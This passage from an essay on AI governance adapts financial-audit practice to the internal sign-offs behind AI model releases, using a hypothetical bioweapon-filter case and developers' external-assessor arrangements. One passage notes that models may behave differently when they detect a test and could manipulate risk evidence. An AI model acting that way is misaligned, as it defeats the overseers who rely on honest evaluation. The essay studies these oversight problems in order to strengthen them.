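California came close to such a requirement in 2024. Early drafts of SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the largest models, would have required a developer's chief technology officer, or someone more senior, to certify compliance every year under penalty of perjury. Amendments that August removed the perjury provision. The bill that reached Governor Gavin Newsom still required the officer to sign an annual statement describing how she had verified compliance, what materials she had reviewed and what testing supported the statement.

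That final version was less threatening than the early drafts but perhaps better designed, because it would have required the officer to explain how she had checked. Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting mainly that it regulated models by their size and cost instead of by the risks of their uses. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote it, left the officer's signature out of SB 53 the following year. The amended RAISE Act and the EU code don't include it either.

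### How a release differs from a financial report

The SEC sets the deadline for a quarterly report, but an AI developer chooses when to release a model, so a reviewer with doubts about a model should find it easier to get more time. OpenAI's board committee obtained delays. In August, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks and was still holding back its largest planned run.

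The pressure on a developer comes from its rivals. Anthropic says in its current policy that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Kemp's chief executive has little reason to fear that a competitor will file its accounts first. A developer sets its own deadline, but the person who asks to move it may have to argue against the whole company's commercial plan.

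Quarterly reports also repeat, so head office can compare Kemp's April form with her January one, and an error in one quarter often shows up in the next as an unpaid bill. But a new AI model may have abilities no earlier model had, so the last approval is a less reliable guide to the next one.

The contrast is weaker than it first appears, because approval of a model isn't quite a single decision. OpenAI reviews a model between stages and, under its governance framework, considers every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if a model's capabilities haven't materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if it considers the model similarly safe or safer. The second exception could matter a good deal when new models arrive quickly, since each report might go without an update because the next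 model is almost ready.

A larger difference is what the signer has to judge. Whether Kemp's distributor can return the pumps has a definite answer, and once she knows it, accounting rules determine most of what follows. An evaluator may have to judge whether a model could help a beginner make a biological weapon, which nobody can safely test in full.

OpenAI describes the decision on whether a model has reached a threshold as a "holistic judgment" based on all the available evidence. It calls most of its risk tiers for loss of control exploratory and says its approach to harmful manipulation is at an early stage. Anthropic recommends that developers make a "strong argument" for safety, but concedes that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. Two competent, careful reviewers could reach opposite conclusions from the same test results.

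Accountants also make difficult judgments, such as estimating how many unpaid bills a company will collect, but in the US they apply standards written by an independent board and used by thousands of companies and auditors. AI developers write their own safety frameworks and can change them quickly. Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. Many of the changes were small or clarified the policy, but a statement that a release "complied with the policy" means little unless it identifies the version.

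OpenAI partly compensates for this uncertainty by being cautious. It has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence. It also treats the abilities found in a one-time test as a minimum, because users may later find ways to get more out of the model. Both practices put the burden of proof on the people who want to release the model, where Thiokol's engineers had expected it to be before the Challenger launch.

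Another weakness of AI evidence is that a model may behave differently when it detects a test, whereas stock in a warehouse stays the same when someone counts it. Anthropic warns that AI systems might eventually do much of the research behind a risk assessment and could manipulate the evidence. If they did, several honest reviewers could approve a release because they all relied on the same misleading results.

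The outside check is also much weaker for AI releases than for company accounts. A US listed company must have an independent auditor examine its annual accounts, and larger ones must also get an opinion on their internal controls over financial reporting. OpenAI's governance framework says only that the company "may" obtain outside input on a model's risks. OpenAI supports assessors who want to publish their own detailed work, after a review for confidentiality and accuracy.

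In November 2026 OpenAI brought in staff from four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, as embedded assessors. They work within an agreed scope and publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Sam Altman, its chief executive, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appeared much more restrictive. The assessors may still find problems that OpenAI's reviewers missed, but they can't insist on seeing everything they would need to judge a release.

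Anthropic has moved some control over outside review away from its managers. Since April 2026, according to Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an external review of a Risk Report and must approve the choice of reviewers. This resembles the rule that a listed company's audit committee, not its chief executive, appoints the auditor. Unlike that rule, Anthropic's arrangement is part of a voluntary policy that the company can amend.

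The EU code goes further by requiring independent external evaluators for the riskiest models. A developer can do without them if its model is similarly safe to one already assessed, or if it searched early and couldn't find anyone qualified. An evaluator also has less power than a financial auditor. If an auditor concludes that a company's annual accounts break accounting rules, the SEC generally won't accept the filing until the company fixes them. But a developer can still release a model that an evaluator considers too dangerous, unless its leadership, its board, or a regulator intervenes.

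## How should an auditor treat layered attestations behind an AI release?

Near the end of a financial audit, the company's chief executive and chief financial officer sign a letter to the auditor confirming, among other things, that they have handed over all the financial records and disclosed any fraud they know of. Auditors call these statements written representations. They closely resemble sub-certifications, and Kraft Heinz relied on Hofmann's form when it made its own representations to its auditors.

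An auditor must collect the representation letter but can't rely on it alone. In the United States, the rules come from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Sarbanes-Oxley created to oversee the auditors of listed companies. Under its standard AS 2805, representations are part of the evidence, but they don't replace the other work an auditor needs to do before giving an opinion. ISA 580, the international standard, is more explicit that written representations are necessary evidence but never sufficient on their own for any matter they cover. Even a credible letter doesn't reduce the other work the auditor must do.

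The letter often overlaps with the auditor's other work. For example, the PCAOB says that even when the auditor's own checks show that a company properly disclosed its deals with people or businesses connected with it, such as a director's family firm, she should get management to confirm it in writing. The letter matters more when the question is what management intends. If a company plans to close a line of business and the auditor can't find enough other evidence of the plan, the PCAOB says she should obtain a written representation as evidence of that intention. An AI developer's promise to keep a monitoring team on call for a year after a release is similar, because nobody can test it on release day.

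### When a signature conflicts with other evidence

Suppose management states in its letter that no customer can return goods, and the auditor then finds the email about Kemp's distributor. AS 2805 requires her to investigate, and to consider whether the statement is reliable and whether she can still rely on management's other statements. The PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the general standard on audit evidence, requires her to do whatever work is needed to resolve the conflict and to consider how it affects the rest of the audit.

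Under ISA 580, an auditor who can't resolve a conflict between management's written statements and other audit evidence must reconsider her view of management's competence, integrity and diligence. She must decline to give an opinion on the accounts if she doubts management's integrity so much that she can't rely on its core statements, or if management refuses to make them. AS 2805 also rules out a clean opinion after a refusal, and the auditor will ordinarily give no opinion or resign.

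Under AS 1105, evidence from a knowledgeable source outside the company is usually more reliable than evidence from inside it, and evidence the auditor obtains directly is better than evidence obtained through someone else. Asking staff is not enough by itself to support a conclusion that a control works. Collecting more of the same kind of evidence doesn't make up for poor quality, so a thick file of clean forms can still be weak support.

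According to a 2013 PCAOB alert, summarised by the Center for Audit Quality (2019), which represents US audit firms, proof that a manager signed off a review is by itself little or no evidence that the review worked. The auditor needs to learn how the manager carried it out. The auditor also can't assume that a control works just because she found no errors in the accounts.

Auditors sometimes break these rules. The SEC's *The Auditor’s Responsibility for Fraud Detection* describes cases in which the agency alleged that auditors ignored red flags and contradictory information.

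### What a signature does prove

In a hypothetical case, an AI developer's chief executive approves the release of a model on 10 June, relying on 40 internal attestations from evaluators, engineers and managers. The approval includes the sentence "The filter blocks requests for help with biological weapons," which the head of safeguards attested to at 4:10 p.m. on 9 June. The developer releases the model on 12 June, and in July its board hires an outside auditor to examine the approval.

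If the signing software is secure, the attestation proves who took responsibility, for what claim, and when. It doesn't prove that the head of safeguards read the test results or that the filter works. Still, the auditor can interview the person named, test the claim, and use the time to help work out what the signer could have known. The SEC used the dates of Tolstedt's sub-certifications in much this way against Stumpf.

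An attestation that contains only the word "approved" is less useful, because nobody can tell what the signer was vouching for. If a developer's records contain nothing more, the auditor will have to write out the claims herself from minutes and published safety documents, then ask each approver to confirm or correct them.

Some claims may be too vague to audit even then. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of auditing AI companies is premature, because companies don't yet make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. That is a serious problem for an auditor who wants to say how dangerous a model is. It is less of a problem for one checking whether a test finished before somebody vouched for its result, or whether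 an evaluator's doubt reached the chief executive, because those questions have definite answers.

### A procedure in eight steps

No financial auditing standard was written for AI releases. The procedure below is based on existing standards where possible, and the last column shows which steps are established audit practice and which are new extensions to AI.

| Step | Access the auditor needs | Basis |
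|---|---|---|
| 1. Match each claim in the top approval to someone with first-hand knowledge | The approval and every attestation beneath it | Adapted from the way auditors divide accounts into separate claims |
| 2. Trace the claim to test results and logs | Raw results, transcripts and records of software versions | Established for accounts |
| 3. Compare signing times with the completion of tests | Timestamps from the signing software and test systems | New |
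| 4. Find signatures that rest on the same evidence | The sources each signer relied on | New |
| 5. Follow every exception upwards | Every draft and summary, in original wording | New |
| 6. Examine refusals, late changes and all-clean records | Edit histories, reminders, and reports to hotlines | Established for management's refusals, otherwise new |
| 7. Interview signers apart from their superiors | Private conversations with staff of the auditor's choice | Interviews are established, but requiring privacy is new |
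| 8. Repeat selected tests | The released model, its safeguards, and computing power | Established for accounts |

Anthropic and OpenAI announced the closest existing arrangements in October and November 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The six team members have company equipment and a workspace in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings but can't veto their reports.

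OpenAI's four assessors have narrower terms. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its six weeks of access as "not comparable" to an employee's. These arrangements are for assessing models, training and safeguards, so an auditor of release sign-offs would need further permissions.

The auditor should begin with the approval for staff use, if the developer has one, rather than wait for the public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing the final version of a model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the controls around a model, for example on whether monitoring covers every place staff use it.

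### From the approval down to the tests

The sentence about the filter came from the head of safeguards, who relied on the manager of the testing team. That manager relied on an evaluator named Colin Marsh, who had tested the filter with requests it was supposed to block. Of the four people who vouched for the filter, only Marsh had seen it work or fail. If the auditor traces a chain like this to its end and finds nobody with first-hand knowledge, the claim has no support, however many people signed it.

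Marsh's results show 2,000 attacks on 3 June, of which six got through. Before using a company's own data, a financial auditor has to check that they are accurate and complete, or test the controls that keep them so. Here she could read a sample of the transcripts to see whether Marsh counted the failures correctly. She should also look in the system's logs for test runs he left out, because a summary that reports only the best of five runs is misleading even if every number in it is accurate.

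OpenAI's current arrangements would partly achieve this. Transluce can review many transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs, as well as safety case documents. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's plan to give METR monitoring records and intermediate versions of the model from its largest reinforcement learning run. METR would set its own priorities within that run. An auditor would need similar freedom, because a developer that chooses which transcripts to hand over can leave out the worst ones without altering any.

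The main problem, visible in the version records, is that the chief executive approved the release based on tests of a filter that was no longer in use. Marsh tested the filter on 3 June. Engineers loosened it on 8 June because it was blocking too many harmless questions from biology students, and the head of safeguards signed on 9 June. Everybody may have acted honestly.

Comparing times can also expose an attestation that someone signed too early. Suppose another manager confirmed on the morning of 9 June that the model had passed a cybersecurity test, but the test didn't finish until 11 June. That statement couldn't have been true when it was signed, but the manager might have seen nearly complete results, so the auditor should ask before drawing a conclusion. The auditor should also ask about a manager who signs nine attestations in six minutes, though she may have read them all the previous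 evening.

Next, the auditor lists the evidence behind each attestation. The heads of policy and security had also signed statements about biological weapons, and both cited Marsh's tests of 3 June. The head of safeguards had relied on the same tests, so three senior signatures rest on one set of results, and all three are out of date for the same reason. The earlier calculations on dependence suggest that the extra signatures add little, so the auditor should count the separate sources of evidence instead of the signatures.

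### Following an exception upwards

Marsh wrote an exception on his form: "All attacks were in English. I did not test long conversations." His manager shortened this to "some limits on coverage". The head of safeguards wrote "minor limitations, accepted", and the chief executive's papers didn't mention it. The auditor should compare the four versions and ask who made each change and why. "Minor" may be a reasonable judgment, but the chief executive couldn't have questioned it without knowing what the limitations were.

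Something similar seems to have happened with Anthropic's Risk Report, which some reviewers see in a private version. In August 2026, Anthropic wrote in the public version that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just below two, considered it more likely too high than too low, and then added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

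The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate, so it wasn't false. But a reader would have come away more certain than the people who wrote the private version. METR could see the difference only because it had both versions. An auditor of release sign-offs would also need the originals and every summary.

Late changes are easier to audit if the developer keeps each version. When Anthropic was revising its February 2026 Risk Report, METR (2026) published both its original review and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences. A developer could do the same with attestations, so that an auditor can see what the head of safeguards signed on 9 June even if someone reworded it on 11 June. The rewording might correct a mistake or remove a claim that the signer had refused to support.

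An auditor should give a refusal to sign the same attention that UC Santa Barbara gives to a dean who won't sign. She should find out why the person refused and who signed instead. A developer may have no record of a refusal if it gave the form to somebody more willing, so the auditor should compare the original list of signers with the final one.

An all-clean record may be good news, but it can also be suspicious. Suppose that each of the 40 signers has a one in ten chance of having a real reservation, independently of the others. All 40 would have nothing to report in only about 1.5% of releases. If the chance is one in fifty, that rises to about 45%. The auditor doesn't know the true chance, but she can estimate it roughly from earlier releases and from other places where people express doubts. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy*, for example, describes a line that employees can use anonymously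 at any hour. If three people reported worries about a model to a line like that and nobody wrote an exception, the auditor should find out why they didn't use the form.

### Talking to signers and repeating tests

The auditor should interview Marsh without his manager or the head of safeguards in the room. She can ask what he tested, what worried him, and whether anyone suggested he change his form. She should also talk to people on his team who didn't sign anything. In the experiment by Lowe and colleagues, people were less inclined to report a superior's fraud once the superior had signed, so a junior evaluator may not mention a doubt until someone asks.

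Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR held about fifteen interviews at Anthropic over eleven weeks, with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. Interviews about a single release could probably go faster, since METR also analysed a good deal of data in that time.

Private interviews would be harder under Apollo Research's terms at OpenAI. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six from Apollo working there for four months. NPR reported that if an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. They can ask to talk to other employees, but a nervous evaluator at OpenAI might not want the company to know about the conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale,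 also told NPR that none of OpenAI's assessors can read its internal Slack messages. Those messages would be an obvious place to look for doubts that nobody recorded on a form.

Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless it can establish the information independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. OpenAI has a reasonable interest in correcting misunderstandings before an outsider publishes them. But the attestation comes from the company under assessment, so by the standards of AS 2805 and ISA 580 it can supplement other evidence, not replace it. If Marsh told an auditor that the filter had changed and the developer attested that it hadn't, the auditor would need the version records.

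The last step is to repeat some of the tests, which financial auditors call reperformance. An AI model can give different answers to the same request, so the auditor has to compare failure rates, not individual answers. Marsh found a failure rate of 0.3%. At that rate, 500 new attacks would produce one or two failures on average. Three failures would be double Marsh's rate, but three or more would happen by chance about one time in five. The auditor finds twelve, and at Marsh's rate that many would occur less than once in ten million such tests, so the filter has almost certainly become weaker.

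She should use Marsh's original attacks for this comparison, because harder ones would produce more failures even if the filter hadn't changed. She should also run a separate set of attacks in other languages and in long conversations, which Marsh said he didn't test.

Controls that depend on people need a different kind of test. A manager might attest that staff will stop a dangerous activity within 30 minutes of an alert, as OpenAI's August procedure required in some cases. The auditor could arrange a harmless test alert late on a Sunday night and time the staff's response.

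Some tests cost too much for an outsider to repeat. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how the company estimated the worst that someone could do with gpt-oss, a model anyone can download and modify, by retraining it to be as harmful as possible. OpenAI asked outside assessors to review its methods and results instead of repeating the work, and published which of their recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected others. A review like this can catch a badly designed test, but the reviewers depend on the company for the results, so the auditor should treat it as weaker evidence than a test she ran herself.

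### How many attestations should the auditor test?

Tracing all 40 attestations could take months. Suppose four of them are unsupported, including the one about the filter, and the auditor picks ten at random. The chance that her first pick is sound is 36 in 40. If it is, the chance for the second is 35 in 39, and so on down to 27 in 31 for the tenth. Multiplying these ten fractions gives a 30% chance that all ten are sound, so she has a 70% chance of finding at least one unsupported attestation.

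| Attestations picked at random | Chance of finding at least one of the four | Chance of picking the one about the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 43% | 12.5% |
| 10 | 70% | 25% |
| 20 | 95% | 50% |
| 30 | 99.8% | 75% |
| 40 | 100% | 100% |

The auditor has a 70% chance of finding something, but she is three times as likely to miss the filter as to pick it. She might find an unsupported statement about the spelling in the user guide and never check anything about biological weapons. A clean sample of ten is also weak reassurance about the other 30. Even if nine of the 40 were unsupported, she would miss all nine about 5% of the time.

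The auditor should therefore test every claim that is critical to safety, and AS 1105 supports this. It allows auditors to test everything, choose specific items or take a sample, and it suggests testing everything when there are a few items of high value, or when other methods can't provide enough evidence about a significant risk. If the auditor chooses items because they look important or suspicious, she can't project the results to the rest.

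The auditor might decide that 12 of the 40 claims could lead to serious harm if they were false. She should choose these herself, before seeing which ones have good evidence, because a developer would have some reason to keep its weak claims off the list. She tests all 12 and a random sample of ten from the other 28. If the filter claim is among the 12 and the other three unsupported claims are not, she will examine the filter and have a 75% chance of finding at least one of the other three. If she instead picked all 22 claims at random from the 40, she would have a 97% chance of finding at least one of the four but would miss the filter claim 45% of the time.

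If she finds one unsupported attestation among the ten random picks, she shouldn't report it as an isolated slip, because there could easily be several more among the 18 she hasn't tested. She should test those too, or at least say that she can't vouch for them. She should also recheck everything else the same person signed, following the rule in AS 2805 about management's other statements.

These percentages hold only if she recognises every unsupported attestation she examines. Real auditors will miss some, particularly if they don't understand the tests, so the true chances of finding a problem are lower.

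### Turning the findings into a conclusion

Financial auditors have four main opinions to choose from. An unqualified opinion is a clean one, and a qualified opinion is clean except for a stated problem. An adverse opinion means that the accounts are materially wrong in a way that affects them as a whole, while a disclaimer means that the auditor couldn't get enough evidence to decide. These opinions apply to a company's accounts as a whole, but similar grades would work for individual claims about an AI release:

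| Grade | When to use it | Example from the invented release |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | The evidence is sound and covers the version released | Monitoring covers every public use of the model |
| Supported with limits | The evidence is sound but has a gap the auditor can describe | The model refuses requests for malware, tested only in English |
| Not established | The evidence is missing, out of date or unavailable to the auditor | The filter works, before the auditor repeats Marsh's test |
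| Contradicted | Good evidence points the other way | The filter works as well as Marsh reported, after she repeats it |

The auditor should distinguish "not established" from "contradicted" because each calls for a different response from the developer. When she discovers the change of 8 June, she knows only that nobody has tested the new filter, which might be better than the old one. Once twelve of 500 attacks succeed, she has direct evidence that it is worse, and the developer should restore the old filter or restrict the model without waiting for her final report.

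The grade for the whole approval should be no higher than the lowest grade among the claims critical to safety. This is better than averaging the grades, which would give an absurd score of 97.5% if 39 claims were supported and the filter claim was contradicted. Under this rule, the auditor would conclude that the evidence contradicted the approval on biological weapons, and she would list the other findings separately.

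She should also separate her view of the approval from her view of the danger. The approval had a serious flaw, but the model might still pose little risk if, for example, it knows too little biology to help much. METR drew a similar distinction in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A single pass or fail would have left out one of these findings.

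Readers also need to know how much of the evidence the auditor saw, and how much of it she can show them. Earlier in 2026, METR staff reviewed another section of the August Risk Report using only Anthropic's internal version of it, and Anthropic could veto publication. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed both restrictions and reported that Anthropic had made no redactions. The later review drew on much more internal data, but Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in the accompanying assessment. This made the later review harder for outsiders to check than the earlier one.

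Transluce plans to report what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It can't publish results about models that only OpenAI's staff use, but the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get its complete findings. An auditor of release sign-offs could use the same arrangement. The board would see Marsh's exception and the names of the people who shortened it, while the public would get the grades, the reasons for them and a list of what the developer withheld.

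### Will staff write for the auditor?

If Marsh knows that an outsider may read his form, he may write it to protect himself. He could list twenty theoretical limitations so that nobody can accuse him of leaving one out, making his one serious worry hard to find. Or he could write as little as possible. Power's argument about professionals who manage the risk to themselves supports this concern, and Ang and Cheng's result on audits may too.

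This is a good objection, and the auditor can only partly prevent the problem. She can reduce it by grading claims rather than people, and by never counting an honest exception against the person who wrote it. In the invented case, Marsh's exception is the best part of the record, and she should say so in her report. She should direct the hard questions to the people who shortened it. She should also rely mainly on logs and transcripts, which the test systems produce automatically, so staff have little chance to phrase them defensively.

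None of this will reassure employees who expect a lawsuit, since a court may be able to obtain the forms whatever the auditor promises. The developer can at least check whether the problem is getting worse by counting how many attestations name a particular test, date and model version before the first audit, and again a year later. If the forms have become longer but fewer name a test, staff are probably writing for the auditor, and the developer should shorten the forms or collect fewer of them.

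### Could a developer do without the signatures?

Even if signatures are weak evidence, dropping them and letting the auditor look only at the tests could leave nobody answerable for the release. Somebody still has to judge whether six failures in 2,000 are acceptable and whether a loosened filter needs a new test. Without names, the auditor wouldn't know whom to ask about either decision, and each manager could later say that another team had made it.

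The law doesn't fill this gap at present, so the internal record may be the only one that identifies who accepted a risk.

The developer could keep people answerable with 12 signatures instead of 40, one for each critical claim from the person best placed to know, along with the chief executive's approval. Each form would name the test and the version of the model, and would lapse if engineers changed the model or its safeguards. Under that rule, the change on 8 June would have cancelled Marsh's attestation, and the head of safeguards would have needed a new test before signing. The other 28 people could still report doubts, but wouldn't have to sign that they had none.
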